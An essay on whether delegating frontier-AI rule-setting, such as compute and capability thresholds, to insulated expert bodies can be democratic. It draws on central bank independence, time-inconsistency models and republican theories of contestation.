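# Unelected expert bodies and AI rules: can the delegation be democratic?

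## What it means to give a public decision to an unelected expert body

A non-majoritarian body exercises public authority, but voters do not elect its leaders and elected officials do not directly manage it. Examples include central banks, competition authorities and nuclear safety regulators. The term comes from political science and means only that the body's authority does not rest on winning a majority, at the polls or in a parliament. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* (Bovens and Schillemans, 2020) cites a count of almost 500 independent regulators in almost 100 countries, covering only seven sectors, including energy, food safety and financial markets. About 85 per cent of these regulators date from the 1990s or 2000s.

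People have long disputed whether a democracy still governs itself when it hands decisions to unelected expert bodies, and the dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. Some rules for the most advanced AI models depend on a number or a test result, such as how much computation was used to train the model or whether it can help a novice build a weapon. Someone has to decide where to set the threshold, and one option is to give that decision to an expert body at a distance from electoral politics.

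### Ministries, courts, committees and standards bodies

*Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) gives the usual definition of a non-majoritarian body. Such a body holds some specialised public authority, separate from that of other institutions, and is neither directly elected nor directly managed by elected officials. The article defines delegation as a formal decision in public law that moves policy-making authority to such a body from elected organs or from organs that elected politicians manage.

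An ordinary ministry fails the second condition because a minister can tell its scientists what to decide, even if they know as much as a regulator's scientists. A body with a formal tie to a ministry can still qualify if it is more than an office inside the larger bureaucracy.

Courts meet both conditions, and political scientists generally include them in the category. But a court waits for someone to bring a dispute and settles it under rules mostly written by others, whereas a regulator writes rules, looks for breaches and grants permissions on its own initiative. For AI rules, courts matter mainly as a place to challenge a regulator.

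An advisory committee has no authority at all. It can recommend that a government ban a chemical, and nothing happens until the government does so. (Ministers may find expert advice hard to refuse, so the boundary is less crisp in practice than in law.)

Private standards bodies are harder to classify. The Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium write technical specifications for the internet and the web, and *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy* (Moss, 2025) lists both among the non-governmental regulators of digital technology. Engineers follow these specifications largely because other engineers do. No legislature gave the two groups this influence, so they fall outside the definition. But a statute can oblige firms to follow a private group's standard, and it then delegates public authority to that group. Thatcher and Stone Sweet's definition of delegation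 expressly allows for a private recipient.

### Insulation and control

Elected institutions design these bodies with six main tools, each of which can increase or reduce politicians' control. Insulation refers to the features that reduce this control and shield a body from electoral pressure.

| Tool | Set for insulation | Set for control |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: the aim and limits that elected institutions write down | One broad aim, fixed for the long term | Detailed aims that legislators revise often |
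| Appointment | Long fixed terms, protection from dismissal | Short terms, dismissal at will |
| Budget | The body's own income, for example from fees | An annual vote in the legislature |
| Reporting | A yearly report | Hearings, audits, published reasons for each decision |
| Override | None, or only by a demanding procedure | A minister may reverse a decision |
| Repeal | Needs a treaty change or constitutional amendment | Needs only an ordinary law |

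The political scientist Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, works from a similar list and adds a rule of thumb that overriding an agency should be neither too easy nor too difficult. If a minister can do it effortlessly, the agency is not independent. If it is nearly impossible, the agency may lose legitimacy. He gives German merger control as an example of balance. When the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the firms may apply to the economics minister, who must obtain the opinion of a second independent body and publicly weigh the harm to competition against the gains to the whole economy. Ministers seldom overrule the office. The European Central Bank (ECB) is at the difficult extreme, because its status, with minor exceptions, can change only if every member state agrees to amend a treaty. Germany's own central bank, the Bundesbank, was also famous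 for its independence, but that rested on a 1957 law that any parliamentary majority could amend.

Thatcher and Stone Sweet define a body's "zone of discretion" as the sum of the powers it receives minus the sum of the controls that politicians can use to shape or annul its decisions. Nobody can calculate this, but the definition shows that a body with broad powers and a strict override may have less freedom than a regulator with modest powers whom nobody can overrule.

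Politicians rarely take back the powers they delegate. Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022), in *Reversing delegation?*, drew together studies of courts, central banks and regulators in Europe, Africa and Latin America and found that even strong political attacks had not led to widespread, lasting withdrawal of powers. Politicians often expanded them. When they did want to rein a body in, they often used controls they already had, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. The institutions may have earned their survival, but powers may also be harder to take back than to give, which would weaken the case for delegation on the ground that it is revocable.

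### What three such bodies decide

A central bank sets interest rates, and in a crisis it may also buy very large amounts of debt. According to Bovens and Schillemans, the ECB spent between 60 and 80 billion euros a month in the programme it began in 2015. A central bank's choices help some people at the expense of others, most obviously savers and borrowers. Many central banks are free to choose how to pursue an aim that others have set (instrument independence) but are not fully free to choose the aim itself (goal independence).

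A nuclear regulator decides whether a company may build and run a reactor, on what conditions, and when it must shut one down. Those decisions depend on some view of how much danger the public should bear. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that Britain's regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

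One job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, is to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director General, sends inspectors, examines states' records of their nuclear material and reports its conclusions. The Board of Governors, made up of representatives of member states, decides whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

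### Where the idea comes from

The modern case for such bodies owes a great deal to Majone. *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* (Majone, 1994) describes a "regulatory state" that governs by making and enforcing rules, whereas earlier governments had owned industries, planned production or run things from a central administration. Majone (1997), in *From the Positive to the Regulatory State*, wrote that "rule making is replacing taxing and spending". Privatisation was a large part of the cause. When the British government sold its utilities, it risked replacing public monopolies with private ones, so it set up a regulatory office for each: telecommunications in 1984, gas in 1986, water in 1989 and electricity in 1990. The United States had used independent agencies since the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

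Majone, the writer most associated with delegation, attached a strict condition to it. He held that regulation is justified only when it makes the economy more efficient by correcting market failures such as monopoly, pollution or buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. Redistributing income may be a good aim, but it belongs to social policy. His reasoning seems to be that experts can take over a decision when better technique makes society as a whole better off, but not when the decision is about who gains at whose expense. In the 1998 paper he concluded that an agency's rulings can affect other areas, as when an environmental measure leads to job losses, and that when these effects are large, they raise value conflicts that only politicians who answer to voters should resolve. The case for delegating AI rules therefore depends heavily on which side of this limit they fall.

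Majone doubted, too, that expertise could carry the case by itself. Taxation is highly technical, yet elected politicians design tax rules in great detail, and parliaments hire experts when they need them. What an elected government cannot easily supply is a promise that outlasts it. It has little reason to favour policies that pay off after the next election, and it cannot bind its successor. Delegation lets it make a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser has given up the power to break it easily. (Economists call the temptation to abandon a policy once others have relied on it time inconsistency.)

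Thatcher and Stone Sweet fitted this into a more general account of why states delegate, in which politicians are "principals" and unelected bodies their "agents". Politicians delegate to make their promises believable, to gain technical knowledge, to save the effort of writing detailed rules, and to escape blame for unpopular policies. A government that wants people to believe its promise has to give up most of its control afterwards, while one that only wants expertise can keep strong powers of review. Anyone who proposes an expert body for AI on both grounds therefore needs to explain which controls the government should keep.

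The account is weaker as a justification for delegation than as an explanation of it, because wanting to escape blame, although understandable, is a poor democratic argument. Thatcher and Stone Sweet acknowledge that it is incomplete even as an explanation. Western European governments made their central banks independent in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low, and countries with similar problems delegated decades apart, often copying one another.

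### Frontier models and the limits on them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Koessler and colleagues take this wording from the British government, whose earlier version said "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve.

A compute threshold is a limit stated as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at $10^{25}$ operations. It classes general-purpose models above that figure as posing systemic risk and imposes stricter duties on their providers.

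A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, beyond which its developer must add safeguards or stop. A developer might set one at the point where a model can guide a person with no biology training through making a dangerous pathogen. The AI company Anthropic pairs capabilities with safety measures this way in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. It quantifies risk tolerance, the harm that a society, regulator or firm is willing to accept. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart, in which a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk is harder to measure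 than compute but is a better guide to danger.

A red line forbids a capability or a use, whatever its benefits. The AI Act sets red lines for several uses, including some forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated parts of life. A red line for a capability might forbid any model that can copy itself to new machines without human approval.

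The EU's legislators wrote the compute figure into law, but the leading AI companies have mostly set their own capability thresholds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of these voluntary commitments as "failing" because they have no democratic authorization. An expert body with power over capability thresholds would therefore often take the choice from a company rather than a parliament, so comparing it only with a parliament can be unfair to the experts.

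### The delegation argument

Put together from these pieces and extended to AI, the case for an insulated expert body runs as follows.

1. Elected institutions can state an agreed aim.
2. What remains is a choice of means, which experts make better.
3. Elected politicians would choose badly, because their horizons are short or because they come under pressure.
4. Others can hold the body to the aim and challenge its decisions.
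5. So a democracy may hand the choice over without ceasing to govern itself.
6. AI thresholds and red lines are choices of this kind.

One can accept the argument as far as step 5 for interest rates and still reject step 6. Inferring step 5 directly from step 2 is a mistake, because knowing more does not by itself give anyone the right to decide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that the philosopher David Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy. The argument therefore also needs step 4. On Rost's account, existing delegation works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the body, assess its performance and revoke its powers.

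Steps 1 and 2 depend on each other, because an aim like "safety" leaves open how much safety to require and what to give up for it. The section on nuclear regulators covers who has answered those questions in practice, and the section on acceptable risk covers whether politicians can settle them in advance and leave the rest to experts. Moss doubts that regulators of digital technology merely carry out what politicians decided, because they have to adapt quickly, and the more discretion they use, the further they move from what the politicians authorised. The section on deep disagreement examines whether step 2 holds when the experts themselves disagree.

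The argument from credible commitment, which comes next, is the main support for step 3, but it may be weaker than it was. The European Commission, Court of Justice and ECB long claimed to be better placed than national democracies to pursue long-term goals. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article on European integration, argues that such claims look increasingly outdated when institutions govern from one emergency to the next.

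Step 4, which has its own section, depends on contestation, the ability of affected people to challenge a decision before a forum that can change it. The section on the IAEA adds a case in which states kept much of the final say. Step 5 faces an objection at least as old as John Locke, who held that a legislature has only the power the people delegated to it and cannot pass that power on. The modern form of this objection, that elected officials must be able to remove those who make the rules, has its own section. Another section covers what conditions would make delegation legitimate and whether frontier AI meets them.

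The sections on compute thresholds and capability red lines test step 6 by looking for value choices in each. Such choices can arise from inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, because how much proof to demand depends on how bad each error would be. The section on AI safety institutes and scientific panels covers boundary work, which means drawing and defending a line between science and politics. The section on current proposals covers who would make the value choices and whether those choices would have political authorization, meaning a decision by an elected institution or directly by citizens that can be revised by the same route.

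## The argument from credible commitment

Majone argued for delegation on the grounds that a government cannot make promises that outlast it. Economists had explained why twenty years earlier, without assuming that politicians are foolish, corrupt or even short-sighted. Their explanation is the best support for step 3 of the delegation argument, the claim that elected politicians would choose badly. But they developed it for monetary policy, and whether it carries over to AI depends on how the mechanism works.

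### Why a sensible government breaks its promises

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used the example of a flood plain. Suppose society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are built, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. The government announces that it will never build them. People who know how governments behave expect it to give in, so they build houses, and army engineers then build the levees. Each decision was the best one available at the time, yet the result is worse than if the government had kept its word.

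Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will be made the same way. People act on what they expect the government to do, so its later choice affects their earlier decisions. By the time it chooses, however, those decisions are in the past, and it has no reason to consider its effect on them. They suspected that this was holding back oil investment in the 1970s. A tax on the "excessive" profits of existing wells would not undo the drilling, but investors who expected such taxes would drill fewer new wells. Kydland and Prescott said explicitly that myopia is not the cause, because their policymaker considers the whole future. As Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, the surprise was that the problem arises even in a society of identical households,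 where nobody's goals conflict.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out a simple version for inflation. Inflation that people did not expect has benefits. It can lower unemployment for a while, and it shrinks the real value of government debt. (They estimated that one extra point of surprise inflation would have taken about $10 billion off the real value of the American public debt in 1981.) Inflation itself is costly, and increasingly so as it rises. With convenient numbers, the government's payoff is

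$$W = 4(\pi - \pi^e) - \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that the public expected. The first term is the benefit of surprise and the second is the cost of inflation. Whatever the public expects, a little more inflation adds to the first term at a rate of 4 and to the cost at a rate of $\pi$. The government therefore gains by raising inflation until it reaches 4.

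| | Public expects 0 | Public expects 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0 | 0 | −16 |
| Government delivers 4 | 8 | −8 |

Suppose the government promises zero inflation. If the public believed it, the government would do better by breaking the promise, with a payoff of 8 instead of 0. The public can work this out, so it expects inflation of 4, and inflation is 4. The payoff is then −8, because inflation that people expect creates no extra jobs. A government that kept its word anyway would do worse, at −16, because inflation far below what people expected raises unemployment. Good intentions do not solve the problem unless the public knows about them. Being able to make a believable promise is worth 8 in this example, the difference between −8 and 0.

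Reputation is a partial remedy. Barro and Gordon imagined a public that, after a broken promise, expects the worst for one period and then trusts the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 8 now and loses it 8 in the next period, which counts for less, so the government cheats and the promise fails. But it can sustain a weaker promise. If it values the next period at 90 per cent of this one, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.2. If it values the next period at half, the lowest is about 1.3. Short horizons therefore weaken the simplest remedy for the problem, although they do not create the problem.

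### Appointing someone who disagrees with you

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a different remedy, in which society appoints a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable prices relative to employment. In the worked example, if the banker counts the cost of inflation four times as heavily as the public does, inflation settles at 1 and the public's payoff, by its own standards, rises from −8 to −0.5.

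The example leaves out shocks, which weaken the case for an even stricter banker. When the price of oil jumps, most people would accept somewhat higher inflation to save jobs, but a very strict banker would not. Rogoff concluded that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite.

This is an odd kind of representation, because people usually defend a delegate by saying that the delegate wants what the public wants and knows better how to get it. Rogoff's banker is useful because they want something different from the public. Choosing such a banker can still be democratic if the legislature does so knowingly, but expertise plays little part in the justification.

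Economists have since found less paradoxical remedies. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the bank shares society's priorities but must aim at an assigned inflation target, set below the socially best rate by exactly the inflation bias. In the worked example, the target would be −4 and actual inflation would be 0. If unemployment does not persist from one period to the next, this works better than Rogoff's banker, because the bank still responds to shocks as society would want. Whoever assigns the target also sets the goal, and the bank chooses only how to pursue it, so the bank has instrument independence but not goal independence.

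### Whether independent central banks keep inflation down

The best-known evidence is a comparison of 16 rich countries by Alesina and Summers (1993), *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. They found that politically controlled central banks were more likely to produce high and variable inflation, but found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment.

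The link between central bank independence and inflation has held up under repeated testing. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found a genuine effect, despite significant publication bias, meaning that journals had favoured certain results. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, reported that the effect is much larger in the long run than in the short run. An ECB study, described in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), measured credibility by how closely inflation followed official targets. It found that a reform of average size raised credibility by 6 per cent after ten years. That gain is modest, and the ECB has an interest in the subject.

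The cause of the link between central bank independence and low inflation is less certain. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* suggested in 1994 that a public that hates inflation may produce both low inflation and an independent bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly suggests that studies of the link may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation and missed the underlying one.

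Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, tested a related idea by sorting countries according to how tightly their institutions constrain those in power. Central bank reform appeared to lower inflation in countries with moderate constraints. It had no effect where constraints were strongest, probably because policy was already decent. It generally had no effect where they were weakest either, because rulers could ignore the law, as Zimbabwe's did after a 1995 act gave its central bank more autonomy. The difference between the middle and bottom groups was not statistically reliable, and the researchers warned against reading their correlations as proof of cause. They also found signs of a "seesaw", in which politicians who lose one policy tool turn to another. After Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, inflation fell and government spending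 rose.

Debelle and Fischer also found that, across rich countries, output tended to fall more in recessions where the central bank was more independent, so independence may have a drawback. If people believe a central bank's promise to lower inflation, they should adjust their prices and wages quickly, and inflation should fall with little lost output. But in the early 1980s Germany, whose Bundesbank was famous for its credibility, lost output worth 3.56 per cent of GDP for each point by which inflation fell, while the United States lost 1.83 per cent.

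Newer work looks at practice instead of statutes. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000. After politically motivated changes, interest rates fell, inflation rose and growth increased temporarily, much as Barro and Gordon's account of temptation predicts. In countries where such changes were the norm, long-term inflation expectations exceeded official targets by more than two percentage points. Expectations showed no such relation to the independence written into law. This may be partly because legal independence is hard to score. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, found striking differences between the standard indexes for some of the central banks they examined.

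If legal independence matters less than its advocates thought, its wide adoption needs another explanation. The political scientist Kathleen McNamara argued in *Rational Fictions* (2002) that the economic case for independence was contested, and that governments delegated largely because an independent central bank had become a mark of sound government, which reassured investors and other states. On her account, they copied one another to gain legitimacy. Independence spread rapidly, mostly in the 1990s, to countries in very different economic circumstances. In 1994, Debelle and Fischer already listed Chile, France, Mexico, New Zealand and Venezuela among those that had strengthened it. Copying would explain this spread, and also why governments that had already beaten inflation joined in. According to IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt, reforms after 2016 increased independence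 in 35 cases and reduced it in 7.

Her account weakens the common argument that so many democracies would not have chosen independence unless it worked. The same caution would apply to an AI regulator that spread from country to country. Her account does not refute the evidence on inflation, however, because a government can adopt a useful institution for reasons of prestige.

### A halt that nobody expects

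In an AI analogue with purely illustrative numbers, a government promises to halt any model that passes a certain capability threshold. Halting one costs 5 now, in lost services and investment. It avoids an expected harm of 10, but most of that harm would come after the next election, so the government weights it at 0.3 and counts it as 3. Since 3 is less than 5, the government does not halt the model. Firms foresee this and build models that pass the threshold.

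Society is left with an expected harm of 10, whereas a halt would have meant a loss of 5. A credible promise would have been better still, because firms would have stayed below the line and no halt would have been needed. This leaves aside what the more capable model might have been worth.

If the decision instead goes to a body whose leaders serve long fixed terms and never face voters, and they give the later harm its full weight, they compare 10 with 5 and halt. Any weight above one half would lead to the same decision. Firms foresee the halt too, so the body may never have to use its power. This remedy assumes that people who don't face elections will care about the distant future, but regulators can have short-term concerns of their own, such as the next budget or a later job in the industry.

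This is a clear case for insulation, but it differs from the flood plain because the only fault here is the short horizon. A far-sighted elected government would have no difficulty keeping its promise. Kydland and Prescott's mechanism appears if hospitals, banks and software companies come to rely on the model within months, so that the loss from halting it rises to 12. Even a body that gives future harm its full weight would then weigh a harm of 10 against a loss of 12 and let the model run. Firms have a strong reason to cross the line quickly and gather customers, because the customers protect them from a halt, just as the houses protect their owners in the flood plain.

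Insulation alone does not help in this second case. One remedy, Rogoff's, is to appoint a regulator who gives the harm more than 1.2 times the weight the public gives it. Another is to decide before anyone depends on the model, when stopping it means a loss of 5. Requiring firms to obtain a licence before training or release would do this, just as nuclear operators need permission before they build. The licence seems much easier to defend to voters than a regulator chosen for disagreeing with them.

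### Disputes about the harm, and races

The example also assumed that everyone accepts the figure of 10. Suppose one party puts the expected harm at 10 and its rival puts it at 4. The rival would refuse to halt even if it gave the future full weight. If it wins an election and lifts the halt, it is acting on a different judgement about the facts, not yielding to temptation. An insulated body staffed by people who believe the higher figure would keep the halt in place, but only because the first party appointed them.

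Central banks largely avoid this difficulty. Few people want high inflation, and statistical offices publish the rate. The ECB study could therefore measure credibility as the gap between inflation and its published target. By contrast, no one can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. The commitment argument works once people agree on what they want to commit to, so for AI it depends on step 1, the claim that elected institutions can state an agreed aim.

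Rivalry between states causes a different failure. A country gets most of the benefit of its own low inflation whatever its neighbours do, but this may not be true of a halt to AI development. Suppose a state faces an expected harm of 10, half of it from a rival state's firms, and would lose 7 by halting alone because those firms would take its customers. Halting alone would avoid only 5 of the harm. If both states halted, each would lose 5 to avoid 10, but each would do better still by carrying on while the other stopped. A far-sighted regulator in one country would reach the same conclusion as a far-sighted minister. To bind each other, the two states would need an agreement and some means of checking it.

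A race between firms in one country is easier to deal with, because a single law can bind them all. Without such a law, each company can only make promises for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

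The new condition refers to competitors, so the company seems to have dropped its original pledge more because of competition than because of short-term thinking. One can defend the change on the grounds that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take its place at the frontier, and the original promise may have been a bad one. But nobody outside the company had to agree to the change, which makes the pledge a poor example of a credible commitment. The company would have had less reason to drop it if it could have relied on its competitors being under the same obligation.

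Insulation inside a company has also had mixed results. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) discusses OpenAI, whose non-profit board had the power to remove the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Caputo also noted that the chief executive appointed the members of the group that reviewed dangerous capabilities, and that they had no protection from removal. Drawing on independent agencies, he proposed protected posts, appointments that the board must ratify, and a safety budget that does not depend on the company's growth, though he thought some outside regulation would still be necessary. A board that can lawfully dismiss the chief executive may still lose if investors and staff side with him, which resembles what Bolhuis and colleagues found about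 central banks whose independence exists mainly on paper.

### Committing by statute

Time inconsistency was originally an argument for rules, not for independent bodies. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to compare simple rules and legislators to adopt one that worked well, so that any departure from it would be obvious to the public. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary rules that took effect only after two years, which would leave little room for discretion. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a central bank following such a rule needs no independence, and that a technical institute could carry out the rule.

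For AI, this would mean that a legislature sets the line and the consequence of crossing it in a statute, and officials only check whether a model has crossed it. This has a democratic advantage, because elected representatives make the choice and can explain it. A statute also does not depend on the character of whoever runs the agency. The drawback is that the line is hard to change. It may soon be in the wrong place, since developers can find new ways to reach the same capability, and a two-year delay before a change takes effect is long in a field that changes within months. Kydland and Prescott would have allowed faster changes in emergencies, but in AI policy both those who want a halt and those who want to lift one could plausibly claim an emergency.

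A mixture may work better than either. FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence* proposes one for the American central bank. Congress would set outer limits on interest rates or on the creation of reserves, and the bank would be free to act within them. It could exceed them temporarily in a crisis but would need Congress's approval to stay outside them. An AI version might let an expert body tighten a statutory limit at once but require a legislative vote to loosen it. That would guard against the temptation to let a dangerous model run, but not against an overcautious body, whose mistakes would stand until the legislature found time to correct them.

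### Whether commitment binds later majorities

A commitment that works will sometimes stop a later government from adopting the policy it wants, even if that government campaigned on the policy and won. This looks like one majority ruling over the next.

This defence depends a lot on how hard the commitment is to undo. If an ordinary law creates the body, a later majority can repeal it, and until then the commitment only forces that majority to act openly and take the time needed to legislate. A government tempted to lift a halt because of a bad quarter before an election will often lose interest if it has to pass a law and wait, but one whose voters have really changed their minds can still go ahead. The defence is much weaker for a body like the ECB, whose status rests on a treaty. It is weakest when the dispute is about the size of the harm, because then the later majority is not giving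 in to temptation.

Declining to commit also binds later majorities. A future parliament can lift a halt, but it cannot reverse an engineered epidemic that an earlier government chose to risk. Supporters of delegation can fairly say they are protecting the choices of people who cannot vote yet. Opponents can answer that a halt also has irreversible effects, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed medicine, so irreversibility alone does not settle which way to commit.

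In practice no law binds as tightly as the objection supposes. Rogoff wrote in 2019 that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking" (quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*). Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan similarly write in *Populism and Central Bank Independence* that independence may become fragile when politicians portray independent institutions as obstacles to the will of the people. A government that wanted an AI regulator to survive a change of majority would therefore need the opposition's agreement from the start. That will be hard to get while the parties disagree about how dangerous the models are.

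## The argument from contestation

Anyone who accepts the commitment argument accepts a regulator that will sometimes defy the voters. The argument does not settle what people can do when they think the regulator is wrong, which is the subject of step 4 of the delegation argument. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives perhaps the fullest answer. He treats the power to challenge a decision as a form of democratic control in its own right, and thinks people control some decisions better when politicians do not make them.

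### Freedom and uncontrolled power

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party. Republicans hold that a person is unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can still act only with the master's permission and has to keep him in a good mood.

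A state has power over everyone inside its borders, and most people cannot realistically leave. Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that state coercion does not dominate people as long as they have an equal share in controlling the government. His test is whether someone who loses by a decision can attribute the loss to bad luck. If a town gets a new prison, its residents should be able to think that the prison had to go somewhere, rather than that officials are hostile to people like them.

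On this argument, expertise does little to make a body legitimate. Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, sets aside theories that rest a state's legitimacy on its benefits or its merits, because neither ensures that people are free of domination. By the same reasoning, a panel of excellent AI scientists whom nobody could check would dominate people even if it treated them well.

### Authors and editors

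*Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) contrasts two ideas of what democracy is for. The familiar idea is that democracy lets a people assert its will through referendums and elected representatives. Pettit concedes that anyone who holds this view must count each transfer of power to unelected officials as a loss. In his own view, democracy exists to make government follow the considerations that people accept as relevant when they argue about policy in public. These include general prosperity or a fair complaint that a plan would hurt the rural poor, but not a firm's wish for higher profits.

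He defends this view only briefly, arguing that a large population is not a single agent, so it is hard to see how it could have a will, and that many people find the idea of rule by the common good attractive. The word "democracy" does not settle the question for the other side either. Pettit (2025) notes in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* that people began to use it in a purely electoral sense only in the mid-nineteenth century, and that the Greek original meant a system in which citizens have a good deal of equal power.

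On Pettit's view, a government can fail by overlooking a policy that citizens' shared considerations support, or by adopting one that only a faction wants. Elections guard against oversights because parties compete to find proposals that people will like. They do less to prevent factional policies, since a majority can vote down a minority's fair complaint and insiders can hide what they are doing. People therefore need the power to challenge such policies.

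Pettit compares representatives to a newspaper's authors and citizens to its editors. An editor can reject or change an article, and authors who expect her to do so censor themselves. Even an article she leaves alone appears only because she allowed it. Citizens who have good ways to challenge government control it in the same ways, mostly without doing anything. In an earlier book, *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit set three conditions for this to work. Officials must decide on the basis of reasons, so that there is something to dispute. People from every part of society need a channel for their objections. And the forum that hears an objection must be able to act on it.

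Challenging decisions one at a time is tiring, so Pettit also wants arrangements that prevent bad decisions. These include constitutional limits, advance consultation, and bodies at arm's length from politicians. He recommends such bodies where electoral interests would distort a choice. The clearest case is drawing constituency boundaries, because politicians have a stake in the result. He also gives the example of setting interest rates, and suggests a commission to review large spending that favours marginal seats.

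Pettit's example of criminal sentencing is more contentious. As governor of Massachusetts, Michael Dukakis kept sentences comparatively light, and the state's crime figures compared well with others. In the 1988 presidential campaign, George Bush drew attention to a horrific crime that a Massachusetts prisoner, Willie Horton, committed while on furlough, and Dukakis arguably never recovered. Other politicians learned never to look soft on crime. Pettit would have a commission of experts and ordinary people set sentencing guidelines by their total costs and benefits. He would do something similar for prostitution and drugs, where voters tend to consider whether they approve of the activity rather than which law does least harm. In all these cases parliament would keep ultimate control but give up control of particular decisions.

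The commitment argument was about a government too lenient to halt a dangerous model. Pettit's argument also covers the opposite error, in which a minister bans something useful after a single shocking misuse fills the news. Frontier AI resembles the sentencing example in this respect. It resembles the constituency boundaries example much less, because politicians who draw boundaries choose their own voters and have no such direct stake in an AI threshold. In setting a threshold, they face the same ordinary pressures as when they write tax law. Even in sentencing, legislatures usually fix the outer limits and leave a commission to write guidelines within them.

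### Equal votes and blind deference

The political theorist Richard Bellamy shares Pettit's idea of freedom but rejects his conclusion. In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) he argues that people reasonably disagree about what the common good requires, so a court or commission that claims to apply it is imposing its members' opinion on others who may be right. Under majority rule with equal votes, each person's opinion counts the same, and parties have to take account of other people's views to win. Bellamy concludes that elections prevent domination and that a body insulated from them brings it back.

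Pettit can reply that a permanent minority may have equal votes and still lose every time. Bellamy thinks such minorities are rarer than critics suppose, because most majorities are shifting coalitions. Their dispute depends partly on how often that is true, which surely differs from one issue to another. More important for AI, Pettit expects that in most cases people will accept the same considerations but weigh them differently, and he concedes that the shared considerations may then favour a vote among representatives, an impartial committee or even a lottery. A dispute over an AI threshold looks like such a case, since nearly everyone cares about both preventing disasters and having useful technology. Anyone who prefers the committee still has to show that politicians would weigh the two for bad reasons. Pettit's argument therefore needs step 3 and cannot replace it.

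The philosopher Cristina Lafont does not object to delegation as such, but in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she objects, on different grounds, to asking citizens to defer blindly. She explains in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that deference is blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about a technical question does not if she has grounds to think that the people deciding it share her values and aims.

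Two common defences of expert bodies fail Lafont's test. The first is that citizens agreed to the arrangement and can revoke it. Lafont answers that by this standard a people who authorised a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could change their minds later. The second is that the experts are probably right. Her example is a decision to allow gene editing of human embryos. A citizen who learns only that the decision is likely to be correct does not know whether that is because the technique is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks. The citizen can obey the decision but cannot work out what else to believe in light of it, and so cannot make it their own. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of Lafont's book, she objects that rule by experts lacks a stage in which someone justifies the policy to the people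 who must comply with it.

On this test, the mandate matters more than the experts' quality. A saver who knows no economics has some idea what to expect from a central bank with a 2 per cent inflation target. If a legislature tells an AI body only to keep models "safe", a citizen has no such guide, because two equally qualified boards could weigh disasters against lost medical research very differently.

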